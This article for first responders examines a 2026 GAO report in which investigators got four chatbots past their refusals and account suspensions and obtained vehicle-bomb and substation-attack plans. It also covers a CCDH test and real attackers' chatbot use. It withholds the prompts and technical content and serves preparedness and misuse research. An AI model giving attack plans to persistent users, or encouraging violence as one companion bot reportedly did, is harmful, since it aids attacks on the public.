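# What the 2026 GAO tests of AI attack planning mean for first responders

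## The GAO report and its four tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies and carries out investigations for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of four chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got a plan for a terrorist attack from each. Two of the plans were for an improvised explosive device (IED) in a vehicle, and the other two were for attacks on electrical substations. GAO's report on the tests, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), became public on November 18, 2026.

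GAO was testing AI products, not the emergency services. But if someone carried out one of these plans, first responders (fire, emergency medical, police and dispatch staff) would handle the first hours. Carey's *GAO* (2026), a story about preparedness, appeared the same day on FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters.

### Who asked for it, and when

Sen. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the report as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Joint Economic Committee, which probably explains why half of it is about economic damage. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), she asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that worsen national security threats and economic harm. GAO used the bomb scenario to represent the national security threat and the grid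 attack to represent the economic one.

The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, with testing in the spring, according to Mascaro's (2026) Associated Press article, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. The 61-page report is dated October 16, 2026, about a month before its release, so some citations give October and others November.

GAO mostly reviews how government functions, but for this report it tested the products of four private companies without telling them. In an interview that GAO published alongside the report, Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity audits, acknowledged that the work was unusual for the agency.

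In a letter of March 17, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a request to GAO that was separate from Hassan's. It asked whether violent extremists' actual use of AI has changed their ability to carry out attacks, how that use has changed the work of federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies work with technology companies to limit it. These are arguably the more useful questions for a police or fire chief. The November report shows what investigators with no intention of hurting anyone could get chatbots to produce, so it does not answer them.

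### How the tests worked

GAO first consulted experts and chose the two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It then picked the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned each one to a scenario and a letter from A to D. Investigators wrote prompts, collected the responses, and worked out with experts which parts of the resulting plans they could safely check. Finally, they interviewed officials from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and SpaceXAI (Grok).

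GAO ran the tests covertly, so the companies did not know that the user was a government investigator. A company that knows about a test can watch the account or adjust the product, and GAO wanted to see the results an ordinary customer would get.

GAO tested each of the four chatbots once, on one scenario. It identified the chatbots only by letter in the published results. It withheld the prompts and the technical content of the plans, and it redacted or modified some of what it did reproduce, such as the timeline from one of the bomb plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked.

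There are 24 ways to match four products to four letters, and nothing in the published results favors one over another. The public report therefore gives no basis for claiming that a particular chatbot wrote the hotel plan, for example. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing which company's chatbot got the bomb scenario, but each chatbot was tested only once, on one of two quite different tasks, which is far too little to rank the products.

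The tests also don't establish how often such an attempt would succeed. All four attempts worked, but that would happen about one time in twenty even if each had only a 47% chance of working, independently of the others. The tests do establish that a determined user could succeed with each of the four most popular products in spring 2026.

### What came back

| Platform | Type of attack | Type of target | Timing in the plan | Safeguards triggered? | Viable, in GAO's judgment? |
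|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific hotel in a major US city | Exact date and time | Yes, but GAO got past them | Yes |
| B | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific convention center in a major US city | Exact date and time | Yes, but GAO got past them | Yes |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations, major US city | None | Yes, but GAO got past them | Yes |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations, major US city | A season of the year | Yes, but GAO got past them | Yes |

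(FedScoop's article describes both grid plans as drone attacks. GAO's own table has one drone attack and one firearms attack.)

The published table lists only a "major U.S. city" without naming it, so a fire chief can't tell from it whether one of the plans concerned a building in their district. The sensible reading is that the type of site matters more than the specific site.

Both bomb plans had an exact date and time, and ABC News reports that both were built around scheduled public events. Local agencies usually know about such events in advance because they require permits and street staffing. One of the grid plans had no timing and the other had only a season, so an event calendar would be of little help with them.

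In every test, GAO's prompts triggered safeguards, the measures by which AI companies block harmful use. The chatbot refused or removed information, or the company suspended the account. GAO then got around the safeguards with techniques that it calls common. Walsh said that one company, in a discussion with GAO about more than 300 of its prompts, counted a third as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections toward something less harmful. Those fractions must be rough, since GAO still ended up with the information it wanted. Someone who gave up at the first refusal would not have got a plan, but GAO's account does not suggest that getting past the refusals took any rare skill.

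The test for "viable" in GAO's table is whether GAO could verify that the information was "sufficient to plan and execute an attack." GAO relied on research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander from the fire department of a large metropolitan area. Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. GAO found some errors of local detail in the plans but still judged them viable. This informed judgment is stronger evidence than an auditor's impression of a chat log, but GAO did not test whether a person with no training could follow a plan to the end.

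### Hours instead of weeks

Each of the four plans took less than 12 hours to generate. Most of the coverage led with this figure, but GAO cautioned that other attempts might be faster or slower, depending on such things as the subject and how experienced the user is.

GAO states on its summary page that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms could turn it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The claimed change is that chatbots reduce the work of finding scattered material, judging it and fitting it together for a particular place and date.

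GAO measured the 12 hours, if loosely, but the "weeks or months" looks more like an estimate. GAO ran only the four chatbot tests and did not time a second group of investigators planning the same attacks with a search engine and a library. It is plausible that the difference is large, since chatbots also save time in ordinary research. But the tests did not measure its size, which would depend heavily on who is doing the planning.

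The tests also did not show whether AI helps less-skilled people plan attacks. GAO writes that AI is "empowering less-skilled individuals by filling knowledge gaps," but it says this to explain why it did the study, and its own investigators wrote the prompts. They may well have been better than a typical would-be attacker at asking persistent, well-organized questions, and they could ask experts to check answers.

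The 12 hours also cover only the production of the plan. An attacker would still have to get materials or weapons, prepare them and travel to the site. Other people can notice those steps, and nothing in GAO's tests suggests that a chatbot eliminates them. The period before them, when someone is only reading and thinking, might get shorter, but police have rarely had much information to act on in that period anyway.

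### No recommendations, and a hearing to come

GAO reports often end with recommendations to a federal agency, which then has to respond, and GAO tracks whether the agency follows through. Neither the contents list nor the highlights page of this report has any recommendations, whether to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security, the AI companies, or state and local agencies. The contents list goes from the test results to "Concluding Observations" and then to the companies' views.

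GAO warns that the technology in its current state can be dangerous and that its misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security. It also notes that AI providers will keep refining their safeguards, and the companies mostly make the same point in their replies. Walsh said more bluntly in the agency's interview that the results were evidence that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them.

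The report creates no new duty for fire departments or ambulance services, and it comes with no money, training standard or deadline, so each agency decides for itself whether to change anything in response.

Congress may do more. Hassan is in line to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when Democrats take control of the chamber in January 2027. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was still chairman in November 2026. On the day of the release, Hassan told reporters that one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress would deal with AI risks and ways to improve safety. Carey reports that the hearing will be in January. Mascaro says only that it will be among the first in the new Congress, which starts in January, and gives no date. A January hearing is therefore planned but not yet scheduled.

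The announced topic is AI safety, so the hearing might have little to do with local preparedness. Hassan's language points toward legislation. "If Congress does not act," the senator said, an AI-planned major attack is a question of "when — not if." That is a political judgment, and GAO's four tests can't confirm it because they didn't measure how many people want to carry out such an attack.

### Two terms from the emergency services

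FireRescue1 filed its story under "Incident Command" and "Mass-Casualty Incidents," among other topics. Fire officers use both terms routinely, but their meanings are more exact than they might seem.

Incident command is the standard US structure for directing a response, from a kitchen fire to a hurricane. One incident commander sets the objectives, and everyone else on the scene works under that person in a fixed set of roles, such as operations (doing the work) and logistics (getting the supplies). The structure grows or shrinks with the incident, and because it is standard, crews who have never met can work together. A bombing complicates this because it is at once a rescue, a medical emergency, a crime scene and possibly a continuing threat, and different agencies are responsible for each. The usual solution is unified command, in which commanders from several agencies direct the incident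 jointly and agree on one set of objectives and one plan.

A mass-casualty incident is an event with more patients than the available crews and hospitals can treat in the normal way. The number of victims required depends on local resources, so a highway crash with eight badly injured people might qualify in a rural county with two ambulances but not in a big city. Once a commander declares a mass-casualty incident, crews stop giving each patient full treatment in turn. They sort patients by urgency (triage), first treat those whom quick treatment can save, and spread patients across several hospitals so that no single emergency room is overwhelmed.

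GAO uses "mass casualties" more loosely, for the intended result of the bomb scenario. In almost any US city, a vehicle bomb at a full hotel or convention center would very likely also be a mass-casualty incident in the responders' sense. The grid scenario, which GAO chose for its economic damage, is less clear-cut because an attack on a substation might injure nobody at the site. Medical emergencies would build up more slowly, as a long power cut affected people who rely on electrical equipment at home to breathe.

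## How emergency-services and homeland-security outlets read the report

Most crews who heard about the GAO tests probably read a news story, not the report. Carey's story is the one aimed most directly at them. FireRescue1 and EMS1, a sister site for ambulance crews, both ran it on the morning of the release under the headline "GAO: AI-generated attack plans raise preparedness questions for first responders."

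### What FireRescue1 and EMS1 emphasized

Everything said here about Carey's article is based on its headline, one-sentence summary and topic labels. These show how the two sites framed the story. They contain no training advice, so they are not evidence that Carey recommended a particular drill.

The summary starts with a senator's plan for a January hearing and then turns to the chatbots' plans for mass-casualty and grid attacks. Both sites filed the article under mass gatherings, mass-casualty incidents, incident command, AI, technology and terrorism. They evidently saw it as a training story. FireRescue1 added a browser-tab title that ends "What fire and EMS should train on." EMS1 didn't use that title, but it labeled Carey's article as EMS training and education.

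The labels fit the two bomb plans better than the two grid plans. Neither site used a label for utilities or power failures, even though the summary mentions grid attacks. The sites may simply have no such category. Still, a chief who finds the article under "Mass Gathering" is probably thinking about crowds and could easily miss the grid plans, which were half of what GAO tested.

EMS1's "Cybersecurity" label is more of a problem, because GAO tested plans for physical attacks. The label could also lead readers to confuse the report with GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, which covers how AI can strengthen both cyberattacks and the defenses against them. That report came out on November 20, two days after the one on attack plans, so a briefing that cites "the November GAO report on AI" could mean either. The attack-planning report is GAO-27-108814, and the cybersecurity report is GAO-27-108458.

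### Ten websites, six articles

The ten websites listed here carried only six articles between them. FireRescue1 and EMS1 shared one. The Associated Press story by Mascaro ran on the site of WGAU, a local radio station, and on Netscape's news pages, and CBS News ran a version of it as *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Nextgov, a news site about federal technology, published *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026), and Defense One republished it for military readers 17 minutes later, under "Threats." Fortune, FedScoop and ABC News each ran their own article. All six articles rely on the same four tests, so a chief who has seen the story on all ten sites has still seen only one piece of evidence.

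The articles differ in emphasis. Mascaro's was online by 5 a.m. Eastern time, nearly five hours before FireRescue1's, and leads with the hearings Hassan is preparing. Carey's summary also leads with them. Dille's summary is about the failure of the chatbots' safeguards. FedScoop's article, published a day later, spends more of its length on GAO's methods and the companies' replies.

Fortune's headline is the most alarming of the group, but the article has some of the best caveats. In *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, Lichtenberg (2026) connects the GAO tests to a week of computer outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, several banks and the National Security Agency. The rest of the headline is about flawed software patches causing trouble at banks and airlines. The tests and the outages have very little to do with each other. Lichtenberg acknowledges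 that GAO's report doesn't address patching and that nobody has blamed a terrorist for the outages, and quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who told Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes."

The caveats are the details a briefing officer most needs, but they come further down, where a reader who stopped at the headline would miss them. Walsh said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample." GAO uses "viable" to mean that a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions," and it did not test every step. One chatbot's map had roads in the wrong places.

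Lichtenberg and FedScoop also report that all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI said GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, and Google said much the same about Gemini. The companies have an interest in saying so, but GAO did test in the spring and publish in November, and AI companies replace their models often. Even so, the same attempt might still work today. Anthropic did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system, and GAO's report cites a June statement in which the company said that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to jailbreaks (techniques for getting a chatbot past its safeguards). Anthropic says it assumes that any single protection can fail and uses several layers of them. Fire and police departments can reasonably assume that getting such a plan is harder than it was in spring 2026 but still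 possible.

### Who has not been heard from

FedScoop, AP and Fortune based their accounts on GAO, Hassan and the four companies, so their coverage gives little idea of how police associations, emergency managers, private security firms or electric utilities judge the report. An agency therefore has little basis for telling its crews that "the fire service" or "the power industry" is alarmed or unconcerned. Public silence from utilities would be weak evidence of their views, since they have good reasons to discuss the security of their sites privately.

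The fire-service press was writing about AI threats before GAO's report, but mostly about AI disrupting the emergency response itself. Firehouse's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* describes a January 2025 event at which the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Fairfax County, Virginia, brought together public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts. Participants worked through scenarios in which AI leads to stronger cyberattacks on 911 centers, for example, or to misinformation that makes people distrust first responders. A dispatch center might reasonably worry more about these scenarios than about GAO's, but it can't cite GAO's tests as evidence for them because GAO tested nothing of this kind.

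### Findings, political statements and inferences

Articles about the report mix GAO's findings, politicians' comments on those findings, and the outlet's own view of what the findings mean for its readers. A briefing should separate the three because they aren't equally reliable.

Dille wrote that guardrails "failed to prevent federal investigators from developing detailed plans." That is accurate because it describes only what happened in GAO's tests, where investigators got past the safeguards on all four chatbots. "AI safeguards don't work" would be a much broader claim, and even Walsh, who was blunt about the result, qualified it with "in this case."

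In a statement on the day of the release, Senator Hassan said a terrorist can log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook." The 12-hour figure comes from GAO, but the people who logged on were government investigators who could call on experts. Hassan may well be right that some terrorists could do the same, and nothing in the report rules it out. But a briefing should attribute the claim to a senator who is arguing for legislation, rather than present it as a test result.

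The claim in Carey's headline, that the plans raise preparedness questions for first responders, is the outlet's inference. GAO's summary of its findings is about AI products and does not mention crews, training or equipment. The inference is still sensible, because if chatbots make planning easier, more people might attempt attacks, and local crews would have to respond.

It is less clear how much the tests should change emergency planning. A vehicle bomb looks the same to an arriving engine company whether its maker used a chatbot or a library, and emergency services were preparing for vehicle bombs long before chatbots existed. The tests are therefore a better reason for an agency to check whether its existing plans for such attacks are adequate than to write a new plan for "AI attacks."

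### Errors to correct before quoting

Some of the coverage departs from GAO's report in ways that could end up in a briefing:

| Coverage | GAO's report |
|---|---|
| FedScoop: two plans for drone attacks on the grid | One plan for a drone attack and one for an attack with firearms |
| Lichtenberg, headline: Washington "caught" chatbots planning attacks | GAO's investigators prompted the chatbots to produce the plans |
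| CBS News, headline: the platforms planned an attack "when asked to" | Every platform refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point, and the investigators worked around this |
| Mascaro: viable plans "within 12 hours of its covert testing" | Each platform took less than 12 hours, so this is not one 12-hour period for all four |
| Carey, label on EMS1: "Cybersecurity" | Plans for physical attacks |

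Most of these are small. Mascaro's story, for instance, quotes GAO's exact wording on the 12 hours a few paragraphs later. The Fortune and CBS headlines are misleading in opposite ways. One makes it sound as if the chatbots were plotting on their own, and the other as if a single polite request was enough.

FedScoop's error matters most to crews because a briefing based on its version would prepare them for two drones and leave out the gunman. If someone has fired shots at a substation, the shooter may still be within range when the first engine arrives, and police would normally have to make the area safe before firefighters go in.

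### Using the coverage in a crew briefing

An officer can rely on the coverage for who ran the tests and when, what kinds of attack and site the plans involved, and the fact that the investigators had to get past safeguards each time. The coverage doesn't contain enough information to warn about a particular building or city, identify the most dangerous chatbot, or judge whether the threat in a crew's own district has gone up. To learn about the local threat, the officer would have to ask local police or the fusion center, a state or regional office where police, federal agencies and other partners share threat information.

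A paragraph that stays within these limits might read:

> In spring 2026, federal investigators got four popular chatbots to produce plans for two vehicle bombings and two attacks on electrical substations. They had to work around safeguards each time. These were tests, not real plots, and the public report does not name the cities. The results do not change our current procedures, including how we report suspicious activity.

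The officer should add a sentence about the local threat only after getting an answer from police or the fusion center. Even "no known threat to our area" is a claim that a news article can't support.

Some published details are better left out of crew briefings. Lichtenberg reports that the grid plans named particular models of drone and firearm and explained how to buy them. Crews don't need to know which models, and written briefings often reach people they weren't written for. Lichtenberg also reports that the hotel plan targeted the parking garage, which GAO's summary table doesn't mention. But a fire department can use that detail, because a garage raises questions about access and structural damage that an open street doesn't.

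Readers can quickly check a news story against the original. GAO put its main findings and the results table in a short highlights section at the front of the report, and its 12-minute interview with Walsh has a transcript. The report is a work of the US government, so an agency can reproduce it in full without asking permission, except for any copyrighted images. Attaching the highlights to a briefing is therefore easier and more accurate than paraphrasing an article.

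Federal guidance written for first responders is a firmer basis for a briefing's instructions than any of this coverage. *Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists several relevant guides. One covers large public gatherings as targets for violent extremists, which is close to the setting of both bomb plans. Another covers partnerships with vehicle rental companies, and Mascaro reports that one of the chatbots suggested renting a vehicle. A third, for ambulance crews and hospital staff, covers recognizing and reporting suspicious injuries and behavior. It might be the most useful of the three to EMS1's readers, because paramedics go into homes and see injuries that police may never hear about.

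## How much the tests and known cases say about local risk

A local threat assessment is an agency's estimate of which attacks could happen in its area, how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. A planner who wants to revise an assessment after the GAO tests has to separate four questions that most of the coverage treats as one. Can a chatbot produce an attack plan? Is the plan sound? Does it give uplift, meaning ability beyond what an attacker could get from other sources? Do real attackers use chatbots this way? A yes to one question is often weak evidence for a yes to another. For example, a chatbot could write a sound plan that the attacker could also have found in a library, or an attacker could consult a chatbot and learn nothing useful.

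As of December 2026, there is strong evidence that chatbots can produce attack plans and fairly good evidence that the four plans were sound. The evidence is weak on how much chatbots add to what attackers could do without them. Some attackers have certainly used chatbots, but it is usually unclear how much this helped them.

### Can a chatbot produce a plan?

In spring 2026, GAO got usable attack-planning output from all four chatbots it tested. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, gives some details from the full report that help show how hard this was. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for subscriptions to three of the products to get higher usage limits. Their prepared prompts failed on all four. GAO had planned to end a test after 24 working hours if a chatbot produced nothing usable, but each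 one produced something usable in less than 12.

Money was no real obstacle, and a day or two of persistence was enough to succeed. But because the tests stopped at the first success, they show that success is possible without measuring how often it happens.

All four companies replied to GAO. In the parts of the replies that Mascaro, FedScoop and Brinsa report, the companies mostly discuss how far the results apply to the products people use now.

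| Company | Reply | GAO's published position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It takes the finding seriously but can't verify it, and it disputes the comparison between models | GAO labels the products only by letter and doesn't rank them. It shared findings with companies that asked |
| Google | GAO tested earlier models, and Google continues to improve them | Companies will keep refining their safeguards, but the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous |
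| OpenAI | By its own count, three of 325 ChatGPT responses fell short of its current policy | The investigators got information that they judged viable from every product |
| SpaceXAI | It works to improve safety with each model release | GAO expects improvements too, and still calls misuse a growing risk |

The percentages are the part most likely to mislead a planner. One company counted about a third each of benign answers, refusals and redirections in response to GAO's 300-odd prompts, which sounds reassuring. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, according to FedScoop. Walsh did not name the company. It might be OpenAI, whose letter covers a similar number of responses, but that is a guess.

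The company's count and GAO's result can both be right. Three failures in 325 responses is a rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, someone who sends 325 prompts should expect about three failures, which may be enough for a plan. A low failure rate per answer is therefore good evidence that casual misuse mostly fails, but much weaker evidence that persistent misuse does.

Some of the companies' enforcement also came too late. According to Brinsa, after the testing one company suspended the investigators' account and two others deleted parts of the chat history, though GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A local agency should not count on a company to stop attackers before they have a plan, even if the company later tells the police.

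All four companies have since replaced the models GAO tested, and GAO's report includes no repeat tests on the newer ones. The newer models are generally more capable, so if the safeguards on one fail, it could write a better attack plan than its predecessor.

An earlier and larger test also found that chatbots would help plan violent attacks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. Roughly 75% of the responses gave "actionable assistance" and 12% discouraged violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* puts the total at 720 responses.

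The two tests differ in design, and their results don't combine into one number:

| | CCDH and CNN | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Ten | Four |
| Apparent user | Teenagers signaling an interest in violence | Ordinary users with limited knowledge of AI |
| What the testers judged | Single responses | A complete plan from each product |
| Main result | About 75% of responses gave actionable help | Four viable plans from four attempts |

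(Engadget says that the accounts posed as 13-year-old boys. Cueto says only that the fake profiles included minors.)

Security Management, a magazine for security professionals, reports in *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* that the researchers posed as users who signaled an interest in committing violence. Their test is therefore better evidence than GAO's of how often chatbots help someone who barely hides that purpose. But an actionable response is much less than a plan. In one of Engadget's examples, ChatGPT offered campus maps to a user who asked about school violence. GAO's tests are better evidence of whether the help amounts to something an attacker could use.

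The 75% is also an average over very different products. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. Yet Claude was one of the four products that produced a plan for GAO a few months later. A chatbot that is good at turning away users who are fairly open about wanting to hurt people can still help a persistent user with a cover story.

Gizmodo thought the CCDH results were limited in scope and statistical rigor, which seems fair. The researchers chose the scenarios and products, and the average depends on both choices. It does not measure the chance that a would-be attacker in a particular county would get a workable plan. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since that test, and they also pointed to newer models after GAO's. New models are real changes, but because the companies gave the same reply both times, planners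 should probably wait for a retest before giving it much weight.

### Were the plans sound?

GAO's investigators visited sites, consulted a bomb squad commander, and found and photographed materials that the chatbots had suggested. They also checked whether buying the materials would trigger any reporting requirement. According to Brinsa, they consulted a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies as well. They did not build a device or attack anything, and GAO says it could not verify every step because of safety concerns and limited time.

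These checks suggest that someone who followed the plans correctly would probably have caused serious harm. They provide less evidence about whether a typical attacker would follow the plans correctly. Even trained attackers can fail. In May 2010, Faisal Shahzad left a car bomb in Times Square that did not explode, although he had received explosives training in Pakistan.

Amateurs could often fail at an attack even if their plan has no serious errors. Suppose an attack has six steps, and an amateur has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. The real number of steps and the real chances are unknown.

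The errors GAO found were in the local details. Mascaro reports that, besides the misplaced roads, GAO noted high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. Chatbots often get this kind of detail wrong because it depends on what a particular place looks like now.

Such errors might give a planner only a little comfort, because an attacker who visited the site would notice a wall or a missing road and could adjust. The visit would give someone another chance to notice the attacker, but this helps defenders only if somebody is watching and reports it. The walls also suggest that ordinary physical barriers still matter against a chatbot's plan.

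For the two bomb plans, the errors matter even less. A hotel or convention center publishes its address, its entrances and often its event schedule, so there is less for a chatbot to get wrong. ABC News also reports that both plans included ways to avoid police attention, so an agency's usual warning signs might not all appear.

The fact that all four plans were for major cities is not a good reason for a rural agency to lower its rating. GAO withheld its prompts, so readers can't tell whether the investigators asked for big cities or the chatbots chose them. There is no obvious reason a chatbot that can describe a convention center in a large city could not describe a county fairground, although it might have less information and make more mistakes.

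### Do chatbots give attackers uplift?

Uplift matters most for a local assessment, but the GAO tests provide the least information about it. Uplift is how much more likely a person is to reach a workable plan with a chatbot than a similar person is with a search engine, books and forums. A chatbot that raised the chance from 55% to 60% would hardly matter, while one that raised it from 5% to 60% would matter a great deal.

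GAO's tests bear only on the chance of success with a chatbot. The tests had no comparison group using ordinary search, so four successes out of four could mean that chatbots add a lot to that chance or almost nothing. The investigators presented themselves to the company as people with limited knowledge of AI, but their own knowledge was unchanged, so their results aren't necessarily typical of amateurs.

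If GAO is roughly right that chatbots cut attack planning from weeks or months to hours, their main help to attackers is saving time, and it isn't obvious how much that increases the number of attacks.

One argument that faster planning raises the risk is that long projects give people time to give up, change their minds or tell somebody. If planning takes an evening instead of two months, some people who would have dropped the idea will get as far as trying to buy materials. This seems plausible, especially for people who act on an angry impulse. The opposing argument is that planning was seldom the obstacle and saving two months of reading helps fairly little, because the physical steps are harder and a chatbot can't do them.

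Both arguments probably hold, but for different people. An attacker with military training or a capable accomplice would gain little from a chatbot, while someone isolated and disorganized, who had a motive but couldn't put a plan together alone, might gain a lot. The average uplift therefore depends on how many would-be attackers there are of each kind, and nobody has good numbers on this.

In a better test, researchers would recruit people without relevant training, assign them at random to work with or without a chatbot, and have experts score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. RAND, a US research organization, published a similar study of biological attacks in January 2024. Teams with a chatbot and the internet did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with the internet alone. The chatbots were 2023 models, far weaker than those of 2026, and a biological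 attack is a very different task from a vehicle bombing. The study is useful here mainly as an example of the comparison that GAO's tests lack.

A threat assessment should describe uplift as plausible, probably greater for less capable attackers, and unmeasured for the two kinds of attack that GAO chose. It should not cite GAO for a percentage increase in risk.

### Do attackers use chatbots?

Some do. The two clearest US cases are both vehicle explosions from 2025, and both happened before GAO began its audit.

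On January 1, 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, was an active-duty Army Special Forces soldier who had shot himself just before the explosion. Seven other people had minor injuries. Six days later, the Las Vegas police said that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

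Police established that Livelsberger asked ChatGPT for help and got some answers. They did not establish that he would have failed without those answers, which seems doubtful for a soldier with a long Army career. The case is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT made him more capable of carrying out an attack.

On May 17, 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. In the criminal complaint against Daniel Park, federal investigators said that records from an AI chat program, which they did not publicly name, showed Bartkus using it to research explosives. Prosecutors accused Park of supplying Bartkus with chemicals and of staying at his home for about two weeks some months before the bombing. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the account was never tested at trial.

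Unlike Livelsberger, Bartkus had no military career, so a chatbot might have helped him more. But if the complaint is right, he also had an accomplice, Park, who supplied materials and shared his interest in explosives. The public record doesn't show how much of his help came from the chatbot and how much came from Park.

ABC News also reports that authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. The article doesn't name the attacks, but they are most likely the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

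In the Florida case, state attorney general James Uthmeier said ChatGPT had advised the gunman on weapons, timing and location, and he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. OpenAI said the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged the attack. They seem to disagree less about what ChatGPT wrote than about how responsible the company is for it. The detail about timing is the most relevant to planners, because the two bomb plans in GAO's tests also had exact dates and times.

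In the Canadian case, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, for misuse connected with violence. It did not tell the police at the time. The ban shows that the attacker discussed violence with a chatbot well before the attack, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot's answers shaped the plan.

ABC News also mentions Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Missiles are much harder to build than the devices in GAO's scenario, so this failure is weak evidence about vehicle bombs. Still, listing only completed attacks would make chatbots look more useful to attackers than they are.

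A chatbot can also encourage an attacker without supplying technical help. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot, and an English court heard that it had encouraged his plan. In the CCDH test, Character.AI actively encouraged violence seven times, according to Engadget. Such encouragement is not uplift in the usual sense because it increases motivation rather than ability, but it could still raise the number of attempts, and GAO did not test for it.

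The number of known cases could grow even if the risk did not. Engadget cites a Pew Research figure that 64% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot. If would-be attackers of that age use chatbots at the same rate, most of them have used one, even if chatbots are useless for planning attacks. Police found search histories in earlier cases because search engines were also widely used. Investigators also now know to look for chat records, so they will find more than they did in 2023.

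The public cases are also biased toward understating how often attackers use chatbots. Police may never learn that an attacker used a chatbot if the attacker deleted the records or used a model running on a private computer. Agencies sometimes keep details of a foiled plot secret for years.

When a new case comes up, a planner can learn more from it by asking the fusion center what the chatbot changed. Did the attacker already know what it told them? Did it affect the choice of place, date or method? Did an accomplice or a manual supply the same information? In many cases no one will know, but an answer to any of these questions is much more useful in an assessment than "the suspect used ChatGPT."

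Planners can compare GAO's two bomb plans with some real cases. None of the cases above is an attack on the electrical grid, so planners have only the tests for the two grid plans.

### A worked rating for a fictional county

Suppose a county has a large convention center and several substations, and its planners rate each threat by its likelihood per year and its consequences on a scale from 1 to 5. The figures below are illustrative, and an agency should replace them with its own.

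The planners first estimate how likely each attack is without considering chatbots. The United States had at least three vehicle bombings in the six years from 2020 to 2025 (in Nashville, Las Vegas and Palm Springs), or about one every two years. Spread evenly over roughly 3,100 counties, that is about a 1 in 6,200 chance per county per year. A county with a large convention center is a more likely target than most, so the planners triple the chance and round it to 1 in 2,000. After talking to the utility, they estimate the yearly chance of a deliberate attack on a substation at 1 in 400.

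They then adjust for chatbots, which takes two judgments. One is the share of would-be attackers who would use a chatbot for planning, *a*. The other is how many times more likely the chatbot makes such a person to get as far as an attack, *u*. People who don't use a chatbot are unaffected, so the likelihood goes up by a factor of

1 + *a* × (*u* − 1).

The planners set *a* at 80% because chatbots are widely used and turned up in both 2025 bombings. They are far less sure about *u*, so they try three values. If chatbots give no uplift, *u* is 1 and the likelihood doesn't change. A *u* of 1.5 raises the likelihood by a factor of 1.4, and a *u* of 3, which would be a very large effect, raises it by a factor of 2.6. They use 1.5 as their main estimate and the other two values as the ends of a range.

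| Threat | Likelihood per year, before | Likelihood per year, after | Range | Consequences, before | Consequences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb at the convention center | 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 770 | 5 | 5 |
| Attack on a substation | 1 in 400 | About 1 in 290 | 1 in 400 to 1 in 150 | 3 | 3 |

The 1.5 is a guess, and GAO's tests neither support nor contradict it. A specific number is still more useful than calling the risk "elevated," because a reader who disagrees can change it and recalculate. The 1.5 is probably a little too high for the vehicle bomb. Two of the three bombings behind the starting figure already involved chatbots, so the adjustment counts some of the chatbots' effect twice.

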